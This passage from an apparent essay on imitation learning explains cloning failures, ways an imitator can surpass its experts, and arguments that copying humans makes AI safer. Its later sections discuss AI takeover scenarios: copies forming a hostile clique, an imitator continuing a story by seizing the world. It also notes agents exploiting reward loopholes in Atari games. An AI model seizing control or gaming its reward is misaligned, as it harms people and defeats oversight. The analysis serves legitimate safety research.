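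Even with a suitable class of policies, training can go wrong. Some methods reduce the practice a learner needs by starting it from states in the expert's record. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that a robot trained this way may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to reach that point itself. They show that it can help to start practice from states visited by a less skilled policy that the learner can achieve, such as those in a clumsier robot's data.

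### Better fitting does not rescue the robot

The algorithm may also fail to find the closest available copy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study behavioural cloning with models that cannot represent the expert exactly. Their results also cover language models. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance:

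H²(p, q) = Σₓ (√p(x) − √q(x))²

Unlike the KL divergence, the squared Hellinger distance is never infinite. If the model class includes the expert, training with the usual logarithmic loss produces a good copy, and the guarantee does not weaken as sequences get longer. If the class doesn't include the expert, training may produce a model whose squared distance from the expert exceeds that of the best available model by a factor proportional to the sequence length. In the worst case, the trained model is useless even though a good one was available.

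Rohatgi and colleagues prove that an algorithm can keep this factor constant, but the one they use is impractical to run. They also prove that no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can stop the factor from growing.

This could matter a great deal for a long text or a long drive, but it would not help the robot with the blocks. The squared Hellinger distance from the person is 1.90 for a robot that fails 5% of the time and 1.55 for one that always fails, so an algorithm that minimized this distance perfectly would still select the one that always fails.

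### Falling back on a goal, or changing the demonstration

When an exact copy is impossible, Christiano's first response is to maximize a reward instead. An engineer could infer the reward from the person's behaviour, or have a rater score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. Christiano calls this response sensible and the only one that is well understood. He still wants to repair imitation, because it might avoid some of the dangers of maximization.

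He also proposes changing whom the robot imitates. A person could operate the robot by remote control, with help from an AI that handles the basic motions. A second AI would then learn from the record of the two working together. If the person stacks the blocks with the robot's own arm, the successful demonstrations take 10 seconds too, and the mismatch disappears. This deals well with the limits of a robot's body, but it is less promising when the model itself is too small, since an assisted person may behave in more complicated ways than an unassisted one.

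The expert can also adapt on purpose. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a version of GAIL's game in which an evaluator acts as the discriminator and the expert cooperates. The expert must always complete the task but otherwise tries to pass for the AI. An expert stacking blocks would find that their speed reveals they are human, and slow down to take 10 seconds. The AI could then match them without knowing what the blocks were for.

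The method can teach the AI only what the person and the AI can do in the same way. If the person can only walk and the AI can only crawl, they share no way of moving.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* uses a video game to show why the demonstrator may need to inspect the evaluator. A human player sometimes collects a star that the AI cannot learn to collect. The evaluator learns to classify any player who collects a star as human. The AI then tries to collect stars and scores few points, though it could have matched the human's score by other means. If the human sees this rule and stops collecting stars, the evaluator has to learn another way to tell the two apart, and training can continue.

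This works without anyone writing down the goal, because the person always completes the task. But the person has to be available and has to know which parts of their behaviour are dispensable. An old record cannot be adapted this way. If an engineer has only a list of the delivery driver's dates and roads, there is no one to ask whether road B was dispensable.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

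An imitator with a capable body can still fail if it relies on the wrong information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car that learns to drive by behavioural cloning from pictures of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on instead of when someone is in the road. The same network learns to watch for pedestrians when the dashboard is masked.

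The mistake rarely shows in the record. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second, and the driver brakes for two seconds in every twenty. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong about the first picture of each braking spell, when the light has not yet come on, and the first picture afterwards, when it has not yet gone off. The rule agrees with the driver on 198 of every 200 pictures, or 99%, but a car that follows it and starts with the light off never brakes.

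De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to what the imitator could see in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the Atari games, they printed the action as a symbol on the screen. Imitators with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better on held-out data but played worse.

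De Haan and colleagues also cited earlier driving results from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which showed the same pattern. Only one of the two networks received the car's past path as input.

| Network | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

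Matching occupancy measures should expose this kind of error, because a car that never brakes does not match a driver who brakes 10% of the time. GAIL recovered on the simulated hopping task, but only after about 1,500 episodes of practice, and it never did better than chance on the Atari games.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose finding out which inputs cause the expert's actions. They train one network to act on any subset of the inputs, with the rest hidden, then test which subset works best. The 30 variables they used to describe a Pong screen have over a billion subsets, so they assume that each variable contributes separately to the result and fit a weight to each. To score a subset, they either ask the expert what to do in selected states or let the network act and record its total reward.

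On the control tasks, using rewards took only tens of episodes. It also restored performance on Pong and one other Atari game, while asking the expert worked on none of them. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is a poor substitute for the true reward. The version that worked best used the game's score, which is a problem for anyone who hoped to avoid stating a goal.

Learning a goal from people doesn't solve the problem either. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers inferred reward functions for three robot tasks from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. The inferred rewards depended on irrelevant features even when the researchers used many choices.

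### When the expert knows more than the copy

The misleading cue is often the imitator's own last action. Experts tend to keep doing what they were just doing, so an imitator that can see its recent history learns to repeat its last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

Hiding the history isn't always possible, because the imitator may need it to work out something the expert could see directly. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies this conflict with a simple game. In each episode, one of five levers is correct. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The imitator doesn't know, but after each pull it gets a signal, sometimes wrong, of whether the lever was correct.

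Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the signal is right 80% of the time. The imitator pulls lever 1 at random and gets a negative signal. By Bayes' rule, the probability that lever 1 is correct should fall from 20% to

0.2 / (0.2 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 6%

A cloned policy treats its own pull as if the expert had made it. An expert would be 36 times as likely to pull lever 1 if it were correct than if another lever were, so the clone computes

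(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.025 × 0.8) ≈ 69%

The clone is now more likely to pull lever 1, even after evidence against it. Each pull makes the next more likely, so it never stops. In Swamy and colleagues' simulations, such clones were still repeating their first choice after 2,000 pulls, and were right only one time in five. Cloning worked in other settings of the game, and a small change in the error rates could determine whether it succeeded or failed. Imitators that learned from the consequences of their own actions matched the expert whenever the signals carried any information.

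Swamy and colleagues found a similar pattern in two simulated running tasks, where only the expert knew the target speed from the start. Giving the imitator its last five steps made behavioural cloning worse but did not harm DAgger, which asks the expert to label the states that the imitator reaches. They also prove that methods like GAIL that compare whole histories can eventually match the expert's average performance, although they did not test GAIL on these tasks. The proof requires that the imitator can eventually work out the hidden fact and that early mistakes are not too hard to undo.

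The delivery driver's copy cannot correct itself later in this way. If the driver knows about an event at the school and the copy lacks that information, the van will have passed the gates before the copy could get it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the theory to hidden facts that change during an episode and to disturbances that the expert cannot see either. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the fixed context of Swamy and colleagues as a special case of the same framework.

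### Robots that follow the background

Large robot models that take instructions in ordinary language still have these problems. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a can of Coke. Each task appeared in only one part of the collection, and the models apparently relied on the scene and ignored the instruction.

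The effect also appeared in π0, another robot model, which was trained on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and a different instruction filmed from viewpoint B. When given the second instruction from viewpoint A, π0 carried out the first.

Xing and colleagues also calculate how strongly such data tie a relevant factor, such as the position of an object, to an irrelevant one, such as the viewpoint. For two equally large datasets with no positions or viewpoints in common, the strength of the link on a scale from 0 to 1 is

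4 / (C + 4)

Here C adds up the variety of positions and viewpoints within each dataset, in bits of entropy. If each dataset has only one position and one viewpoint, C is zero and the link is perfect. With 16 equally common positions and 16 equally common viewpoints in each, C is 16 and the link falls to 0.2. A million episodes therefore help less than one might expect if each laboratory films the same few tasks from the same few angles. Sharing positions and viewpoints between datasets weakens the link further.

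Sometimes engineers can repair the data. In a test from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each movement appeared more often with one background colour, and the robot learned to use the colour as a cue. A method called Cupid traced failures to the demonstrations responsible, and the robot succeeded in 84% of trials after the data was rebalanced. Cupid had to be given information about which trials counted as failures.

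*GABRIL* (2025) instead uses a record of where the human expert was looking. This can show that a driver was watching the pedestrian rather than the dashboard, but not why the pedestrian mattered. *What Matters, When?* (September 2026) still describes robustness to irrelevant visual details as unsolved for large pretrained robot models.

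## Whether an imitator can do better than its expert

An imitator that fails to copy its expert exactly usually does worse than the expert, but some imitators do better. In their survey of imitation learning, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call this a common point of confusion, since the purpose of imitation is to reproduce the expert's behaviour and not to discover better strategies. Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "better than the expert", which can mean at least four things:

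- **A better average.** The copy's trips take less than the delivery driver's average of 11.0 minutes.
- **A better best performance.** The copy's best attempt beats the expert's best attempt.
- **More work.** The copy works faster, or many copies work at once.
- **New abilities.** The copy can do something that no demonstrator could do.

An exact copy cannot have a better average, because in the same environment it earns the same return as the expert under every reward.

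Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, distinguish beating the average demonstration from beating the best one. An exact copy produces good and bad attempts in the same proportions as the expert, so its best attempt in a hundred is typically as good as the expert's best in a hundred. But it may be able to make more attempts. If the quality of a songwriter's songs follows a bell curve, the best of 10 songs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above. A copy that wrote 1,000 songs while the songwriter wrote 10 would probably produce the better best song. Somebody would still have to find it among the other 999, which takes a way of scoring songs. (Quantilizers, which sample from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution, need a score for the same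 reason.)

An imitator that matches its expert exactly can still do more work than the expert, because many copies can run at once. A firm could install the driver's copy in 20 vans and make 20 deliveries each morning, averaging 11.0 minutes each. The fleet would also cross the pedestrian square about once in 50 mornings, compared with once in 1,000 for the driver. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis add that the expert is often a slow algorithm. A network that imitates it can answer quickly and handle problems too large for the original.

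### Averaging errors away

The simplest way to improve the average is to take the expert's most frequent action every time. For the driver, this means using road A every morning, which takes 10 minutes instead of an average of 11.0.

Engineers can move towards this rule gradually by lowering the temperature τ, which controls how random a model's choices are. If the model gives action a the probability p(a), at temperature τ it takes a with probability proportional to p(a)^(1/τ). At τ = 1 the model reproduces the frequencies it has learned, and near τ = 0 it almost always takes the most probable action.

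Suppose all the drivers at another firm share a bad habit left over from an old road closure. They take B on 60% of mornings and A on 40%, and average 13 minutes. The table shows how lowering the temperature affects a copy of each record.

| Temperature | Original driver: share on A | Average minutes | Shared habit: share on A | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.9% | 11.0 | 40% | 13.0 |
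| 0.5 | 94.1% | 10.3 | 30.8% | 13.5 |
| 0.25 | 99.6% | 10.0 | 16.5% | 14.2 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 10.0 | 0% | 15.0 |

Always copying the most common action removes one driver's lapses, but it also makes the imitator repeat the other drivers' habit every time. The rule helps only if the right action is the most common one, which usually means that the errors are scattered. The right action doesn't need a majority. If experts choose it 30% of the time and spread their errors evenly over ten other actions, each wrong action is chosen only 7% of the time.

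The Boltzmann model needs nearly the same condition to identify the best policy. A low temperature also removes the trips on B whether or not they were lapses, and can remove useful randomness. For example, someone who plays rock, paper and scissors almost equally often is hard to beat, but a copy that always plays the slight favourite loses this advantage.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

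In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested how temperature affects chess play. From about a billion online games played in 2023, they trained three models, each on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Their input did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each record gave the result only after the last move, so a model could not use it when choosing moves.

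Zhang and colleagues rated each model by playing it 100 times against each of three levels of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, but did not exceed the players they learned from at a temperature of 1. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed them at any temperature.

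The next table comes from 100 games that the first model played against Stockfish's lowest level. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each move.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Chose Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The average gain of about two percentage points is small, but much of it came from a few positions, some of which gained more than five points. This is what one would expect if a low temperature mainly prevents occasional blunders. The same effect probably helped the version of Maia for the lowest rating band outplay the people it learned from.

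Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, an imitator needs a low temperature to outperform the best player it copies. Suppose k players are equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, and their average rewards are R₁ to R_k. An exact imitator of the mixture then earns (R₁ + … + R_k)/k, which cannot exceed the best player's reward. A low temperature favours the moves with the most support among the players, and choosing those moves can earn more than any single player does.

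They suggest that the third model failed because its training games were less varied. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random errors. The moves in their data become less varied as the rating limit rises. But they could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game, and with three models they could not separate the effect of variety from that of strength. Stronger players may also share more of their remaining mistakes, which voting would not remove.

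The study is good evidence that an imitator can perform better on average than any of its experts. It is not evidence of new abilities, as Zhang and colleagues warn. Their models became better at avoiding errors, which does not require finding solutions that a human expert could not find.

*Otter* (2026) shows the same effect in a model of human chess. It reports that the model predicts too few blunders, as do all earlier models, and attributes this to blunders being rare and so carrying little weight in training. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that correctly gave a blunder a probability of 5% would still never play it if it always chose the most probable move. Because it blunders less than the humans it imitates, the model is a less faithful copy but a stronger player.

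Copying a strong player doesn't guarantee strength either. *CHSM8* (2026) describes 14 chess models, each made by training the same base model, rated 1886, on one player's games. The training improved prediction of the player's moves in 13 of the 14 cases, by at most 3.2 percentage points, and all the models stayed within 40 rating points of the base model. With only 1,000 to 10,000 games per player, the training changed the base model's style slightly and had very little effect on its skill.

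### Combining experts who know different things

Voting helps little when most experts share a misconception. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study voting and two other ways an imitator can do better than each of its experts. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew some of these facts, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

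In the test of voting, each expert knew a random share of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 spread their votes across different wrong answers.

An imitator may also do better than its experts if each expert mostly handles the cases they know best. Suppose one driver takes 10 minutes for a delivery in the north of a city and 20 in the south, and another driver does the reverse. Each would average 15 minutes over both districts. If each makes 90% of the recorded trips in the district they know, an exact copy of the record averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 minutes in both districts, four minutes faster than either driver, without any change of temperature. This is consistent with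 the proof by Zhang and colleagues, who assumed that every expert was equally likely to have answered any question. It is also consistent with the guarantee for exact matching, since the copy is no better than the combined record.

Abreu and colleagues confirmed this with experts who each knew as little as 1% of the facts. The model's accuracy was close to perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own subjects. At the weakest level of specialization tested, an expert was still five times as likely to write a fact from a fully familiar subject as one from a wholly unfamiliar one.

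The third possibility comes closest to a new ability. One expert may know which country a person was born in, and another may know that country's capital, but neither can name the capital of the person's birth country. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on separate facts and on 80,000 examples of combined facts that a single expert could know. The model correctly answered 34% of questions whose two facts came from different experts, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Allowing it to write out the intermediate step raised this to more than 60%.

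So an imitator can answer questions that none of its experts could answer. But the experts had all the necessary facts between them, and they made no errors in this test. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover "skill discovery", in which a model would acquire a skill that its sources did not contain, even as separate parts.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

To help an imitator outperform its expert, an engineer can tell the system which demonstrations are better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of this kind called T-REX. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, whereas T-REX finds one that gives higher-ranked demonstrations higher scores. A reinforcement learning algorithm then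 maximizes that reward.

Let R(i) and R(j) be the total rewards that a network assigns to two demonstrations. T-REX models the probability that j is better as

P(j better than i) = e^R(j) / (e^R(i) + e^R(j))

and adjusts the network until these probabilities agree with the ranking. The network can then score behaviour better than anything in the record. In the main tests on Atari games, the demonstrations came from partly trained programs, which Brown and colleagues ranked by their true scores. T-REX saw the screen with the score hidden. The table gives five of the eight games, with the best of three training runs for T-REX and GAIL.

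| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221.3 | 0.28 |
| Space Invaders | 332.9 | 600 | 1,032.5 | 370.2 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2.0 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,345.8 | 0 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. With demonstrations from human novices, it beat the best one in three of five games. It outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games even when the rankings came from online workers, who ranked between 63% and 88% of pairs of demonstrations correctly.

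The imitator got its score on Q\*bert by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. The trick earns points, so it is a new ability as measured by the game. It is less clear whether the person who ranked the demonstrations wanted this behaviour.

The driver's case shows how a learned reward can go wrong. Suppose a manager ranks trips on road A above trips on road B, and the network can use only each trip's duration in minutes. It learns that shorter trips are better. If each minute saved is worth one unit of reward, the network assigns a 99% probability to A being better than B, and 98% to a six-minute trip across the pedestrian square being better than A. A system that maximizes this reward crosses the square every morning. The manager would have ranked such a trip last, but a record of 250 mornings would probably not contain one.

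Rankings take work, so in the same year Brown, Goo and Niekum proposed D-REX, which generates its own. It clones the demonstrator, makes the clone take random actions at various rates, and ranks the results on the assumption that more randomness makes behaviour worse. Suppose D-REX compares trips by the driver's clone with trips on roads picked at random, and always prefers the clone's. Road A is then preferred in 0.799/(0.799 + 0.2) ≈ 80% of the comparisons between A and B. Under the formula above, A's reward is 1.39 higher than B's and 6.68 higher than the square's.

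These are the same values that inverse reinforcement learning gave the three roads. The improvement comes from maximizing the reward instead of matching the driver's frequencies, so D-REX takes A every morning. With the drivers who share a bad habit, it would choose B. In a problem with one state, D-REX therefore amounts to taking the most common action. Its assumption that randomness makes behaviour worse is also a claim about the goal. Picking roads at random takes 10.3 minutes on average, which is faster than the driver, so randomness makes things worse here only if crossing the square is bad.

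In larger tasks D-REX can generalize from features that many states share. It beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, although on Q\*bert it did so by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Brown and colleagues also prove that a learned reward is sure to lead to a better average than the demonstrator's if

J(π\*) − J(demonstrator) > e + 2δ/(1 − γ)

Here π\* is the best policy, δ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and e measures how far the learned policy's behaviour is from π\*'s. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 2. The demonstrator must therefore fall far enough short of π\* to allow for these errors. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that in complex tasks more randomness may not always make behaviour worse, and proposes inferring the demonstrators' different skill levels from mixed data instead.

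The T-REX paper cites a 2008 proof by Syed and Schapire that a system can be guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator with even less information, namely which features count for a policy and which count against it. If minutes and crossings of the square both count against a policy, then always taking A improves on the driver in both respects. If passing the school also counts against it, always taking A is worse in that respect, and knowing which features count against a policy is no longer enough to tell whether always taking A is an improvement.

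### Adding curiosity or a reward

Newer methods keep imitation as part of the objective and add something else to it. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, add curiosity to a method based on GAIL. They look for the policy π that minimizes

max_r [ J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ] − λ · I(π)

The first part is the usual distance from the expert, measured over a class of possible rewards r. I(π) is a bonus for reaching situations that a model of the demonstrations predicts badly, and λ sets its weight. The expert's own policy would be the best solution without the bonus, with a value of zero, but adding the bonus generally makes a different policy best.

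This method exceeded the expert on Atari and MuJoCo tasks. In many games, players who reach new situations also tend to score points, so curiosity is a useful guide. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such methods may lead an imitator to pursue something that the demonstrations do not imply. For example, if the driver's record contained no trip across the square, a curious imitator would favour crossing it.

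In their 2025 paper on going beyond expert performance, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis combine imitation with the task's actual reward. Their system, DIIQN, sees the states an expert passed through but not the expert's actions. It tries actions itself and assigns to each of the expert's steps the action that produced the most similar change. For each of its own decisions, it then looks up what the expert did in a similar state, and compares the two actions using its current estimates of their returns:

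weight = σ( β [Q(expert's action) − Q(own action)] )

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply it does so. This weight helps determine how much DIIQN learns from the expert at that point. Suppose the reward is minus the minutes driven and β = 1. If the expert took B and DIIQN took A, the weight is σ(−15 + 10) ≈ 0.007, so the expert's choice hardly counts. DIIQN also allows for the estimates being poor early in training.

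DIIQN earned up to 130% more reward than a standard reinforcement learning system that had no expert. That figure measures how much the expert helped, not how far DIIQN surpassed the expert. The framework also assumes that the expert and the learner have the same objectives, and someone has to supply the reward.

### Which departures count as improvements

An imitator can only get a higher average score than its expert by behaving differently from the expert. Training it to match the expert doesn't favour differences that raise the score, though an imperfect match can produce them by luck. In the D-REX tests, GAIL scored 2,700 on the hopping task, where the best demonstration scored 1,168. On the running task it scored 85, where the demonstration scored 188.

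An imitator can reliably outperform its expert only if an engineer adds something that distinguishes improvements from other changes. DIIQN uses a reward, and T-REX uses a ranking. D-REX assumes that adding randomness makes performance worse. Lowering the sampling temperature makes the imitator favour the most common actions, which helps only if those actions tend to be right. Each addition is a claim about what the expert was trying to do or how the expert fails to do it.

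Lowering the temperature also involves such a claim, even though nobody writes down a reward or compares two demonstrations. The engineer could just as easily favour the expert's rarest actions, but favours the common ones because they believe the expert usually gets things right. The drivers with the shared habit show that this belief can be false.

However, it is a weaker claim than a reward function, and a mistake in it does less damage, because a system that takes the most common action in each state does only what the experts often did there. This saves the original driver one minute a day. T-REX with time as its only feature saves five minutes by sending the van across the square.

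## Why a copy of a person is thought to be a safer target

An imitator that stays close to its expert misses most of the improvements described above, but it also avoids dangerous shortcuts, such as sending a van across a pedestrian square. Some researchers who worry about very capable AI consider this a good trade. They want a system that acts as a person would because people, despite their faults, rarely do the things these researchers fear most.

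Christiano's version starts from a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do and does the same. No user is literally in a machine's situation, so on Arbital he imagines the user operating the machine by remote control. If the user can see things that the machine can't, the machine predicts the user's action from its own sensors. The copycat is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. Christiano finds this assurance exceptionally simple and robust, but he doubts that real systems can offer it, because a machine that can't copy a person exactly, such as the slow robot stacking blocks, has to do something the person wouldn't.

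Michael Cohen (2019), in *Just Imitate Humans?*, asked whether imitation alone could protect the world from dangerous AI. He proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio, and logging what they type in response. The people could be happy and earnestly try to follow instructions. An engineer would fit a policy to their keystrokes, freeze it, and run a great many copies at much faster than human speed. The copies could help stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

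The most developed version comes from Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let everyone die would be a poor imitation of any person on both counts, and easy to tell from one. Since an advanced imitator will probably imitate well, they conclude that it would very probably not cause extinction. They add that anyone who disagrees should have to justify every step with care. (They also answer arguments that an imitator might contain an agent with aims of its own, which a later section covers.)

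### What the argument assumes

All three versions rely on the same premises:

1. A person in the imitator's position would not do the catastrophic thing.
2. The imitator's behaviour in that position is close enough to the person's.
3. Nothing in the imitator's later training pulls it towards a different target.

A copy can be safe without capturing what the person wants. If a delivery driver avoids a square, an exact copy will avoid it just as reliably, whatever the driver's reason, so a copied habit can protect pedestrians as well as a copied goal. In the discussion of his 2019 proposal, Cohen counted human inefficiency as a safety feature, because people "optimize lazily and with common sense". If he is right, an engineer who removes the inefficiencies that critics complain about may also remove some of the protection.

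The versions of this argument differ in strength. Christiano's phrase covers every act, whereas Cohen and Hutter argue only that extinction is unlikely, so a copy of the driver could run someone over without contradicting their claim.

### Whether a person would be safe in that position

The people who have failed to take over the world each had one body, thought at human speed, and needed other people's cooperation. Their failure is weaker evidence that someone who could run as a thousand copies would also fail. One commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* objected that people are fairly benign when they have little power relative to others, but often stop being benign when they gain it. The commenter expected a group of powerful imitations to become a clique hostile to real humans.

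Cohen was fairly sure that seven billion copies would be enough for his plan, one to monitor each person on Earth, and thought that further discussion might persuade him that 1,000 would do. Identical copies, however, could all fail in the same way. Suppose one person in a thousand would abuse such a job. Among 1,000 different people there would be one abuser on average, with 999 colleagues who might object. With 1,000 copies of one person, there is a 99.9% chance that none would abuse it and a 0.1% chance that all would. The expected number of abusers is one in both cases, but if the copies abuse the job, nobody is left to object. Copying many households, which Cohen's design allows, would restore some of the variety.

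The copies would also face situations that nobody has recorded. Another commenter pointed out that an imitation would have to make plans in which it can duplicate itself, think faster with more hardware, and never get a hug. It might also work out what it is. Cohen agreed that if strange observations would lead real people to suspect they were inside a computer, an accurate imitation of them would suspect it too. He doubted that this would end in everyone's death if the original people were well adjusted. He proposed testing all such worries by asking what the real people would do if someone called them in to choose the next action.

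That test is sensible when engineers can put real people in the copy's situation. If the copy knows it is one of a thousand, engineers can only ask people to imagine being in that position, and people may be wrong about how they would behave.

Cohen's other answer was that operators could keep control by deciding what the copies saw and very easily rewarding or punishing them. He called this "a dictator's dream", and acknowledged that it would come close to a catastrophe of its own if the copies could feel imprisoned. The other main participant in the discussion worried that so much power might corrupt the operators' values. The first premise would therefore apply to the operators instead of the copies, since the operators would hold the unusual power.

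The second half of Cohen and Hutter's observation is more convincing. Very few people want humanity to end, and even if copies of people seized control, running faster or in greater numbers would give them no obvious reason to start wanting it. But rule by a small group of copies would still be a disaster, and Cohen and Hutter's conclusion does not exclude it.

### How close is close enough?

Suppose a copy matches the driver except for one small error. It gives a probability of δ = 0.0001 to something the driver never does, such as driving along the pavement, and scales down the probabilities of the driver's own choices to make room. The behavioural cloning loss, averaged over the driver's choices, then rises by

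−ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0001 nats per decision

The driver's own unpredictability accounts for a loss of 0.508 nats, and in a record of 250 mornings chance alone typically shifts the average by about 0.04. An engineer looking at the loss would have no hope of noticing the error. Yet the probability that the copy drives along the pavement at least once in 10,000 decisions is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

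At one decision each working morning, 10,000 decisions take 40 years. A fleet of 20 vans makes them in two years, and a machine that decides ten times a second makes them in 17 minutes. Copies were built for their speed and numbers, both of which make rare errors more likely.

Watching the copy would be a better check than measuring its loss. If the tests resemble the real work, about 30,000 test decisions give a 95% chance of seeing the copy drive on the pavement at least once. Lowering the temperature also helps. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance that the copy drives on the pavement at least once in 10,000 decisions falls to about 0.015%. However, the copy then takes road B much less often than the driver does, and lowering the temperature fails in any situation where the wrong act is the copy's most probable one.

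The calculation is a serious objection to the word "never" in Christiano's phrase, but a weaker one to Cohen and Hutter's conclusion, because taking over the world would require a long series of coordinated actions. If errors occur independently with probability 0.0001, ten particular errors in a row have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. But errors may not be independent. The cloned lever-pullers described earlier treated their own mistakes as the expert's choices and kept repeating them. Similarly, a system trained on many people's behaviour might commit one criminal act by chance and then predict what a criminal would do next.

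Cohen and Hutter discuss a scenario from a story by Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator of human text treats its own past output as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story by taking over the world. They reply that a human author could describe how the character takes over the story's world but couldn't write a plan that would work in the real one, so the imitator would produce fiction. This argument assumes that the imitator is no more capable than the authors it copies. The experiments on combining experts' knowledge show that this is not always true, but they involved answering questions whose two halves came from different experts, which is much less demanding than making a working plan to control humanity.

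A copy can also be accurate on average and wrong about something important. One commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* supposed that the people in the house value authentic experiences but never have a chance to show it. The imitation might then fill the universe with people living in virtual reality who don't know their lives are fake. Cohen responded to worries about slightly wrong values in general by arguing that modelling people as indifferent to human life would be an extreme error, and that smaller errors don't seem world-ending. That argument addresses the fear of extinction but not this example, in which everyone survives.

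### A guarantee, and asking when unsure

Cohen also gave a mathematical reply. Suppose the system considers a set of possible policies that includes the household's true policy, and starts by giving each a probability above zero. It then acts on whichever policy is most probable given the record. With enough data, the probability it assigns to any event will be within ε of the true probability, even for events far in the future.

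This guarantee deals with rare errors directly because it covers whole sequences of decisions. With ε = 0.01, the chance of an act that the household would never perform is at most 1% over the next 10,000 decisions, so the average chance per decision is at most about one in a million. But the result assumes unlimited computation and does not establish how much data is enough. Cohen acknowledged that real systems would need approximations. The guarantee also depends on the true policy being in the set, and cloning can go badly wrong when it isn't.

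He also described a system that asks for help. Before each decision, it calculates how much it would learn from seeing what the people would do, measured as the expected KL divergence of its updated beliefs from its current ones. If this exceeds a threshold ε, the people choose the action. Otherwise the system samples one from its current mixture of hypotheses.

In the roadworks example, suppose the system gives equal weight to two hypotheses about what the driver does when road A is slow: the driver either keeps to the old frequencies or always switches to B. On an ordinary morning both hypotheses make the same predictions, so asking the driver would provide no information about which is right, and the system chooses a road itself. On the first morning of the roadworks, the expected information gain from asking is about 0.42 nats, so the system asks. This partly answers the complaint that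 a copy can't respond to changes outside its record, as long as the system can detect the roadworks and its hypotheses include both of these.

The rule also limits how far the system can stray when it acts alone. The expected gain equals the average, over all hypotheses, of each one's divergence from the mixture, weighted by the system's belief w in that hypothesis. The true policy's share of that average can't exceed the whole, so

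w(true) · KL(true policy ‖ mixture) ≤ expected gain ≤ ε

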